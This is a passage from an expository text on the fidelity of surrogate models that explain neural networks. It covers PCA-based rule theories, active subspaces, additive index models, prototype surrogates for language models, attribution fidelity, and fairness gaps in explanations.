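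In that last experiment the indirect method did better than the direct one, reaching 77.5% accuracy, though it took 43 hours per person. So it is not settled which method is better either.

All these results come from ten of the 54 people. Fossemò and colleagues (2022) chose the people with the most accurate networks, and also favoured those whose answers were balanced across the three classes. A network that has learned someone's tastes poorly may well behave more erratically and be harder to imitate, so scores could be lower for the other 44 people.

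Local surrogates had much higher fidelity. Fossemò and colleagues added random noise to the features of one pair to make 105 neighbours, and fitted a theory to the network's answers on them. With the 15 features from the indirect method, the theories matched the network's answer on the original pair 86.1% of the time at a noise level of 0.1, and 98.1% of the time at 0.001. But at the lowest noise level, almost all of the neighbours can have the same label, which leaves little for a theory to explain. Local theories also take longer to compute. With 190 neighbours each, explaining all 105 test pairs would take nearly 12 hours, compared with less than two hours for one global theory.

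### What happens when components become features again

The theories from direct PCA have fewer than two constraints on average, so they look very sparse. But each constraint refers to a component, and every component mixes all the features. The theories become readable only after the analyst replaces each component with the few features that have large loadings, and the fidelity in the table was measured on the original theories.

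We can estimate how much the swap leaves out. Fossemò and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the absolute loadings, with shape 1.3 and scale 0.1. Under that distribution, about 5% of features pass the test, as they say, and those features hold only about 37% of a component's total squared loadings. The readable version would then omit features that hold the other 63%. (This is a rough figure. The paper cites p-values below 0.05 from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as evidence of a good fit, but in that test a low p-value counts against the fit.)

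A second set of scores, which compares the theories with people's stated tastes, suggests that the loss matters. People in the survey also rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10, and the networks never saw those ratings. For each learned theory, Fossemò and colleagues built a reference theory with the same features but with signs and priority levels taken from the ratings. For example, if a theory's only rule penalises browning and the person rated browning 3, the reference also penalises it and the two theories always agree. If the person rated it 7, the reference rewards browning and the two theories disagree whenever the recipes differ in browning.

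| Inputs to ILASP | Accuracy against tastes, 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 58.79% | 57.90% | 65.78% |
| Indirect, 8 components | 70.98% | 60.95% | 63.56% |
| Indirect, 17 components | 65.65% | 61.71% | 65.65% |
| Direct, 5 components | 51.49% | 50.29% | 52.13% |
| Direct, 10 components | 57.59% | 57.21% | 59.49% |
| Direct, 15 components | 58.98% | 59.43% | 58.98% |
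| Direct, 20 components | 58.41% | 58.29% | 63.68% |

Direct PCA with ten or more components is nearly as accurate as using all the features. The methods differ more in recall, which ranges from 40% to 57% for the indirect method and from 26% to 37% for the direct one. A constant guess would get 33%. Fossemò and colleagues attribute the direct method's lower recall to overfitting and to overly simple theories. The swap from components to features is another likely cause, because the reference theory needs features that people have rated, and people haven't rated the components.

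The reference for these scores contains only the features that the theory already uses, so a theory can omit a person's strongest taste without lowering its score. The formula also treats likes and dislikes unequally, turning a rating of 1 into a dislike at level 4 but a rating of 10 into a liking at level 6. A good copy of a network that has misread someone's tastes should also score badly.

### Directions chosen from the network

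PCA fails on $f=x_1+5x_2$ because it ranks components using only the inputs. An easy improvement is to compute all the components and keep those that explain the most variance in the network's output. This would select the second component and raise the R² from 26% to 74%. The fit would still be imperfect because the network responds to a single direction, $x_1+5x_2$, and no component points in that direction.

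Active subspaces find such directions from the network's gradient ∇f, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, define the matrix

$$C=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{T}\bigr]$$

and take its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each one is the average squared slope of f along that direction. The analyst keeps the n directions with the largest eigenvalues and fits a surrogate to those alone. In the example, the gradient is (1, 5) everywhere, so

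$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&25\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 26 and 0. The eigenvector for 26 is proportional to (1, 5), so a surrogate with this one input copies the network perfectly. An eigenvalue of 0 means that the output never changes along that direction.

When the discarded eigenvalues aren't zero, they limit the error. If g is the best function of the n directions that the analyst kept, and m is the number of features, then

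$$\text{RMSE}(g,f)\le K\sqrt{\lambda_{n+1}+\dots+\lambda_m},$$

where K depends on the input distribution and equals 1 for independent standard normal inputs. PCA offers no comparable guarantee, because the variance of a discarded component says nothing about how steeply the network responds to it.

The bound can still be a poor guide to the best direction, as Constantine and colleagues show with the function

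$$f=5x_1+\sin(10\pi x_2),$$

where both inputs are standard normal. The sine is a small, rapid wobble, but its slopes are steep. The average squared slope is 25 along $x_1$ and about 493 along $x_2$. (The paper prints 526.4 for the second, but a squared cosine that oscillates this fast averages one half, which gives 493.5.) The method therefore picks $x_2$. The best surrogate in $x_2$ alone has an R² of 2%, and the best one in $x_1$ alone has 98%.

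Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, explain that active subspaces minimise an upper bound on the error, and that a different direction may minimise the error itself. They divide the inputs into regions and find separate directions for each. This can only lower the upper bound, but they construct a function for which it raises the actual error.

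Constantine and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the directions of the active subspace. The analyst fits a polynomial in those directions, adjusts the directions to reduce the squared error, and repeats. They tested this on a simulation of an aircraft wing's drag with 18 shape parameters. Directions estimated from 10 gradients were about as good a start as directions estimated from 20,000. But every starting point, including random directions, led to roughly the same error on new shapes. Using four directions instead of one cut that error by about half.

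They studied a slow simulation, but the method also applies to networks. An analyst with access to the weights can compute gradients exactly. Someone who can only send queries can estimate them by changing one feature slightly at a time, which takes 41 queries per applicant for forty features. The network has to return probabilities or logits for these estimates, because hard labels have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

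A surrogate built on derived inputs isn't necessarily readable. If a bank's data has forty features, each direction has forty weights, so a surrogate with four directions has 160 weights, plus a function of four variables that can't be plotted.

### Curves over combined features

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, deal with both problems by giving each direction its own curve and penalising the weights:

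$$g(x)=\mu+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\,h_k(\beta_k\cdot x).$$

Each $\beta_k$ is a direction, each $h_k$ is a curve learned by a small subnetwork, and each $\gamma_k$ scales its curve. All three are trained together. An L1 penalty on the β weights pushes each curve to use few features, and another on the γ weights switches off unneeded curves. If every direction contains a single feature, the model is the additive surrogate from the previous section.

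Combined features let the model express interactions that ordinary additive curves can't. A product of two features is the difference of two squares:

$$x_3x_4=\tfrac14(x_3+x_4)^2-\tfrac14(x_3-x_4)^2.$$

Vaughan and colleagues generated data from a sum of four terms plus noise: a straight line in $x_1$, parabolas in $x_2$ and $x_5$, and half the product of $x_3$ and $x_4$. A sixth feature had no effect. They allowed the model up to 20 curves, and the trained model used five. Three matched the single-feature terms. The other two were parabolas in combinations of $x_3$ and $x_4$, as expected, because a product can be written as a difference of two squares. The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, and noise alone accounts for 0.0025.

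This is harder to read than a table of coefficients, because the reader must notice that the two parabolas have opposite signs and add up to a product. Plots of each feature's effect with the others held at zero don't help, because $x_3$ has no effect when $x_4$ is zero and vice versa, so both plots are flat.

The second test used the function $e^{x_1}\sin x_2$, which the model can only approximate. The model used two curves, one over roughly $0.46x_1+0.34x_2$ and the other over $-0.43x_1+0.33x_2$. Its squared error was 0.0122 against a minimum of 0.01, so it missed less than half a percent of the function's variance. But a reader could not tell from the two curves that the data came from an exponential multiplied by a sine.

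Vaughan and colleagues trained these models on the data itself, so they give no fidelity scores. Their examples show that the form is flexible and that the penalties can remove irrelevant features, at least with four to six independent inputs. They also propose training the models on another network's outputs, but leave it to future work to measure how much is lost by doing so.

### Prototypes for text

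All these methods need inputs that people can interpret. A language model that sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative receives a sequence of word fragments, and a weighted sum of word fragments explains little. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) derives readable inputs by comparing each sentence with a set of example sentences, or prototypes.

The ProtoSurE method splits a review into sentences and uses a separate text encoder to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It does the same for all the training sentences, groups them into clusters, and takes the centre of each cluster as a prototype. Training then adjusts the prototypes and fits a linear classifier to predict the language model's answers from the similarities between sentences and prototypes. To show what a prototype stands for, the method displays the training sentence closest to it.

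In their example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, which has a weight of 0.95 for "positive". The sentence therefore adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about helpful staff and a good breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total of 2.02 is higher than the negative score of 0.45, so the surrogate classifies the review as positive.

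Wei and colleagues report an average agreement of 89.6% between their surrogate and the language models. In their main table, the twelve scores for three models on four datasets range from 70.2% to 98.6% and average 89.0%, although the table gives the average as 87.4%. The method needs little data. On hotel reviews, 128 examples gave 96.5% agreement with one model, and 1,024 examples gave 98.4%. The methods they compare against only assign importance to parts of the text and make no predictions, so it isn't clear how well a simpler surrogate would have agreed with the models.

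ProtoSurE can also use attributions from the language model to give more weight to the words that influenced the model's answer. This raised agreement by less than one percentage point on average, so an auditor who can only send queries would lose little agreement without the attributions.

As with principal components, the derived inputs hide some of the complexity. The encoder is itself a neural network, and a reader has to trust that a similarity of 0.92 to a sentence about clean rooms reflects cleanliness rather than, for example, an enthusiastic tone. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally improved the explanations on their measures, but 4,000 prototypes are too many for a person to read. The surrogate also scores each sentence separately and adds up the results. If a guest writes "The room was clean. That was the only good thing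 about it," the first sentence contributes as much as it would in a glowing review.

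## Whether matching outputs means matching reasons

Suppose the bank records two figures for every applicant's income. The applicant states $x_1$ on the form, and the bank estimates $x_2$ from deposits. Both are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The network's score is their average, $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$. One analyst uses the surrogate $g_1=x_1$, and another uses $g_2=x_2$.

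Both surrogates have an R² of 0.995. A loan officer who reads $g_1$ will tell applicants that only their stated income counts, and one who reads $g_2$ will tell them that only their deposits count. Both officers are wrong, and fidelity on ordinary applicants gives no reason to prefer one surrogate to the other.

To see why, we can rewrite any linear surrogate in terms of the sum and difference of the two incomes:

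$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=(w_1+w_2)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+(w_1-w_2)\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

Half the sum has a variance of 0.995, and half the difference has a variance of 0.005. Fidelity therefore depends almost entirely on whether the surrogate gives the two incomes the right total weight. It hardly depends on how the surrogate divides that weight between them, which is what the applicant wants to know.

To find the division, the analyst has to change one income, leave the other alone, and query the network again.

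| Intervention | Change in network | Change in $g_1$ | Change in $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both incomes by 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise only stated income by 1 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Raise only deposits by 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |

Real applicants mostly resemble the top row, where all three models agree. The other two rows rule out both surrogates.

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that the network uses. Suppose a network declines any applicant who has either of two nearly identical warning flags. For an applicant with both, removing either flag alone doesn't change the decision, so an analyst might conclude that neither matters. Testing all four combinations of the flags avoids this mistake.

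Interventions also produce odd inputs, such as an applicant with a high stated income and almost no deposits. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn that a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. One precaution is to start with small changes. The two incomes in this example typically differ by about 0.14, so a change of that size stays within the range of real applicants. Such a small change is still informative because the network's outputs contain no measurement noise.

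Real data often contain features that are nearly copies of each other, like the two temperatures in the bike-rental records. Such pairs may also explain part of the instability of extracted trees, since a new sample can change which of the two a tree splits on.

### Agreement on predictions and on what drives them

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026) measures this problem in language models. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so researchers often study an open model and hope their findings apply to the closed one.

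Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model M and prompt x, they recorded the log-odds of "yes":

$$\ell_M(x)=\ln P_M(\text{yes}\mid x)-\ln P_M(\text{no}\mid x).$$

They then deleted one sentence i at a time and recorded the change, which is that sentence's attribution:

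$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i)=\ell_M(x)-\ell_M(x\text{ without }i).$$

Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity between a stand-in S and a target T are the squared correlations of these quantities:

$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T).$$

Over all pairs of models, median fidelity was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Measurement noise doesn't explain the lower figure, because repeated measurements put the ceiling at 0.91 or higher. Shuffling the attributions gave 0.175, so the models' attributions do partly match on which sentences matter. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median attribution fidelity to 0.17.

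Much of the apparent gap between language models' agreement on answers and their agreement on reasons comes from pooling questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no". For GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all prompts, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the two groups were measured separately.

Two models can have correlated outputs when all they share is a tendency to answer correctly. Suppose each has average log-odds of +2 when the answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", with a standard deviation of 1 around those averages. Even if their variations around the averages are unrelated, the pooled correlation is 4/5, so r² is 0.64. Attributions don't have this problem, since subtracting two log-odds for the same prompt cancels anything that shifts both.

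| Prompts compared | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Answer is "yes" and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Answer is "no" and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The last two rows reverse the original result, but the reversal is exaggerated. Keeping only prompts on which both models are right narrows the range of log-odds, which usually lowers a correlation. In the middle rows, which are a fairer comparison, the two kinds of fidelity are about equal.

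For open models, Chlenski and colleagues also measured mechanistic fidelity, which compares how the models' internals respond. A model's log-odds equal $z\cdot v$, where z is the list of activations in its last layer and v is a fixed direction that separates "yes" from "no". If deleting a sentence changes z by $\Delta z$, then

$$\Delta\ell=\Delta z\cdot v=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z,v).$$

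The size of the change, $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$, correlated strongly between models (median r² of 0.84), but its alignment with v correlated weakly (0.20). Attention, the weights that set how much each part of the text feeds into the processing of the rest, correlated most strongly (0.90), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median r² of 0.002). So an auditor who saw nearly identical attention patterns in two of these models would learn almost nothing about whether the same sentences drive their answers.

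The stand-ins in this study are other language models, not sparse surrogates. They weren't fitted to the target's outputs and can't be read as explanations, so we can't use the figures of 0.72 and 0.45 to predict how well a small tree would do. A tree also has no counterpart to attention. The warning about pooling still applies, though. An accurate tree and an accurate network will agree on many applicants simply because both are accurate, so an analyst who knows the outcomes should score agreement separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted.

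Attribution fidelity can also be measured when the surrogate is a tree, because it requires only queries to the tree and the network. The analyst changes the same input feature for both models and compares how their outputs change. The changes to the feature have to be large enough to cross the tree's thresholds, since the tree's output is constant between them.

The language-model results also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. In about a third of prompts, one sentence strongly supported the answer. On those prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the others. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it could be trusted as a stand-in for GPT-4o.

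### Comparing Shapley values

For models of tabular data, analysts can compare a surrogate with its target by their Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) call the similarity of these values "internal fidelity" and credit the approach to Messalas and colleagues (2019) and Velmurugan and colleagues (2021). The name is a little misleading, because the check compares how the models' outputs depend on their inputs, which analysts can do without looking inside either model.

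Whether it catches the mistake in the income example depends on the kind of Shapley value. The calculation treats some features as known and fills in the rest, drawing them either from the whole population or only from applicants who resemble the applicant being explained on the known features. The table gives both versions for an applicant with $x_1=x_2=2$. The first number in each cell is the share for stated income and the second is the share for deposits.

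| Model | Unknown features drawn from everyone | Unknown features drawn from similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| $g_1$ | 2.00, 0.00 | 1.01, 0.99 |
| $g_2$ | 0.00, 2.00 | 0.99, 1.01 |

In the right-hand column, deposits receive half the credit even for $g_1$, which does not use them, because the stated income can be predicted almost exactly from the deposits. Both surrogates would pass a check based on those values. An analyst who wants to know which inputs a model uses needs the left-hand version, even though it queries the model on unlikely combinations of inputs.

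*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* proposes comparing how two models rank the features by Shapley value, because equally accurate emulators can rely on different ones. Its score is based on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure of how good a ranking is. In the usual form, the analyst lists the features in the surrogate's order, writes down the target's attribution $a_j$ for the feature in position j, and computes

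$$\text{DCG}=\sum_j\frac{a_j}{\log_2(j+1)}.$$

The score is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the surrogate's feature ranking divided by the DCG of the target's own ranking. If the target's attributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, a surrogate that ranks the three features in reverse order still scores 0.62. A score of 0.8 or 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible score.

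The paper studies engineering simulations, where computing Shapley values on the simulator would take thousands of slow runs for each case, so it compares emulators with each other instead. Two emulators can agree, however, and both be wrong about the simulator. Someone explaining a neural network used for loan decisions can usually run that many queries and compare the surrogate with the network directly.

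### Scoring the explanation that readers see

Kumar and Ahuja study concept-based explanations of image networks. These methods search for directions in the network's activations that correspond to concepts, such as wheels or windows, and give each concept an importance for each class. To test these explanations, earlier researchers often passed the concepts through extra components that weren't shown to readers. One such component was a small neural network with about a million trained parameters, so a good score could reflect the extra network rather than the explanation.

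Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness, uses only the parts that the explanation contains:

$$\hat y_i(x)=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}(x).$$

Here $c_{ik}(x)$ is the strength of concept k for class i in image x, $\alpha_{ik}$ is the concept's importance, and $\hat y_i$ is the resulting logit. They report the mean absolute error in the logits over all classes, and also an error in the probabilities:

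$$\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-\hat p_i\rvert,$$

averaged over images. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of known quality for ResNet-50, a standard image network trained to recognise objects in photographs. One used the exact weights of the network's last layer, one kept the correct directions but had random importances, and one was completely random. They compared their measure with those from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. Each cell gives the probability error, followed by the share of images for which the explanation and the network predict the same class.

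| Measure | Exact weights | Random importances | Completely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate Faithfulness | 0.00, 100% | 0.86, 97.5% | 0.88, 1.3% |
| ICE's measure | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 100% | 0.88, 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.87, 9.0% | 0.87, 9.0% | 0.13, 97.6% |

ICE's measure doesn't detect the random importances because it doesn't use importances. ConceptSHAP's measure scores random concepts higher than perfect ones, apparently because its extra network learned the classes from the random concepts.

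Scoring a surrogate by agreement on decisions can be misleading. With random importances (top middle cell), the explanation still picked the network's class for 97.5% of images, although its probabilities were almost completely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods, allowing each five concepts per class. ICE's explanations matched the network's class for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.63. The best method, which finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, matched the class for 99.2% of images and had an error of 0.195. On a second network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the same method was off by 3.7 years on average. Adding concepts helped only some methods, and the gains levelled off quickly.

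Sparse surrogates should also be scored only on what the reader receives. The fidelity scores for the recipe theories built on principal components were instead for a different version from the one readers would see.

Despite its name, Surrogate Faithfulness compares outputs, and it covers only the network's last layer. If two directions almost always activate together, explanations that divide the weight between them differently will get nearly the same score, as the two income surrogates did. So a small error doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, although a large error is good evidence that it is unfaithful.

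### Fidelity for different groups of people

A surrogate's fidelity can also differ between men and women or between racial groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained networks on four datasets and fitted two global surrogates to each, an additive model and a small decision tree. None of the models received the person's sex or race as an input (race was the grouping for law students and defendants, and sex for the other two datasets). On held-out people, they measured how far agreement in the worst group fell below the average:

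$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j),$$

where F is the agreement over everybody and $F_j$ is the agreement in group j. They also averaged the differences between pairs of groups. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Prediction task | Number of groups | Shortfall of worst group: additive, tree | Average difference between groups: additive, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 5 | 13.5, 11.5 | 7.3, 7.4 |
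| Income above $50,000 | 2 | 0.8, 1.1 | 2.4, 3.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 | 1.2, 1.1 | 2.2, 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.6, 2.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 21 points comes from the local method LIME. The global surrogates show a large shortfall only on the bar exam data. That test set has about 2,000 students in five groups, so the figures for the smallest groups are probably rough. Balagopalan and colleagues also balanced the outcomes when they trained this network, because 95% of the students passed. Without balancing, the average differences were 3.0 points for the additive model and 3.9 for the tree.

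The group with the worst explanations isn't always a minority. In the income data, the additive model's worst group was 0.8 points below average and 2.4 points below the other group, which implies that it made up about two-thirds of the people.

A gap in fidelity between groups can also arise because one group is easier to predict, not because the surrogate neglected the other. Suppose the bank's network declines 5% of employees and 30% of self-employed applicants. A useless surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the network on 95% of employees and 70% of the self-employed, a gap of 25 points. An analyst should therefore compare each group's fidelity with what a constant prediction would achieve in that group.

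Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by oversampling the smaller groups before fitting the trees, but this didn't help consistently.

Equal agreement across groups wouldn't be enough for a fairness audit anyway. A common measure of fairness is demographic parity, the difference between two groups in their average output. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate's parity gap differs from the network's by exactly

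$$\mathbb{E}[g-f\mid\text{group 1}]-\mathbb{E}[g-f\mid\text{group 0}].$$

The direction of a surrogate's errors matters. Suppose the network declines 20% of women and 20% of men, and a tree disagrees with it on 3% of each. If the disagreements are all extra rejections of women and extra approvals of men, the tree declines 23% of women and 17% of men, and an auditor who relies on the tree will see a six-point gap that the network doesn't have. Someone can also choose a high-fidelity surrogate that makes a model look fairer than it is.

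It is less clear how much these gaps affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a network's prediction and an explanation. When the network is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% of the time with a poor one. The first figure comes from a study of people judging beer reviews, and they assumed the second. Under these assumptions, lowering a group's fidelity by 15 points lowers the officer's accuracy for that group by at most 0.4 points. This result depends on the assumptions and isn't evidence about real admissions.

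In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of group gaps in LIME rather than in global surrogates. In their simulations, the gap reached 27.6 points when a feature had a different effect on the outcome in each group. It reached about 4.5 points when the training data covered only part of one group's range, and 1.6 points when one group was scarce or the network lacked a relevant feature. Collecting more data about a small group may therefore do little to narrow the gap if the problem is that one simple formula has to describe two different patterns. A global surrogate also has to describe both patterns, so it probably faces the same difficulty.

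Other researchers have extended the question to text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, so differences between explanations can't come from the rest of the sentence. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the justifications that language models write for their own decisions. It reports that the quality of these justifications varies with the demographic group of the person concerned. However, it describes its faithfulness score as a heuristic, not a direct measure of the model's reasoning.

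### Whether an imperfect surrogate can explain anything

Balagopalan and colleagues present unequal errors as an extension of a 2019 argument by Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argued that a surrogate with imperfect fidelity must be wrong about some inputs. A reader can't tell which ones by looking at the surrogate, so any particular explanation might be false. If the surrogate had perfect fidelity, it would compute the same thing as the network, and nobody would need the network. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a readable model from the start.

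Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares small surrogates to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. That is false of every real gas, but people still learn from the law how pressure depends on temperature. Páez suggests that a rule list or a sparse tree can similarly help non-experts understand how an opaque model works overall, by highlighting the most important features and their effects. Unlike most toy models, however, a surrogate represents another model rather than something in the world.

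Rudin's claim about perfect surrogates is too strong if it means they are useless. The smallest exact tree for the pulsar forest had 12 leaves, while the forest had 43, so the same function can have a much more readable form. A company that finds such a tree should probably use it and drop the original. An outside auditor can't make the company switch but would still benefit from the tree. "Perfect" must also mean matching the network on every possible input. A surrogate that matches the network on every real applicant could still give different outputs in the income interventions.

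Rudin's claim about imperfect surrogates is true, but they can still be informative. Researchers found a dangerous pattern using the imperfect tree extracted from the diabetes forest, and they could rely on that pattern because they checked it against the forest.

The comparison with toy models has a weakness, though. Physicists know what the ideal gas law leaves out and that it fails at high pressure. The fitting program determines what a surrogate leaves out, and nobody may know where it fails. Analysts have an advantage over physicists in that they can query a network about almost any case. Fidelity scores for each leaf and each group can give readers some knowledge of where the surrogate fails.

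The income example raises a harder problem for Páez. Leaving out a minor influence is ordinary idealisation, but $g_1$ leaves out an input that matters exactly as much as the one it keeps. If the surrogate is meant to highlight the features that matter most, it has failed, even with an R² of 0.995. Both surrogates still correctly show that income of some kind drives the score. The toy-model defence is therefore more convincing for broad claims ("this network relies mostly on income") than for precise ones ("deposits don't affect the score").

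Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that machine-learning models used in science are highly idealised toy models. A surrogate for one would then be a toy model of a toy model. Scientists who want to learn about the world from the surrogate have to worry about both idealisations, but fidelity measures only how well the surrogate matches the network. Eshbaugh stresses this point in separating agreement with a network from agreement with the data.

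Yuan and colleagues watched seven experts from a bank explore a financial model through surrogate rules. The experts almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even when a rule had more, which suggests that people simplify a surrogate further as they read it. Several wanted to change a threshold and see whether the prediction would change, but the software didn't support this.

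That kind of test matters most when an explanation is given to one person. If a tree attributes a loan rejection to high debt, the loan officer can check that the network also rejects this applicant, then lower the debt in the file and query the network again. If the network still rejects the applicant, the officer shouldn't promise that paying off the debt would help.
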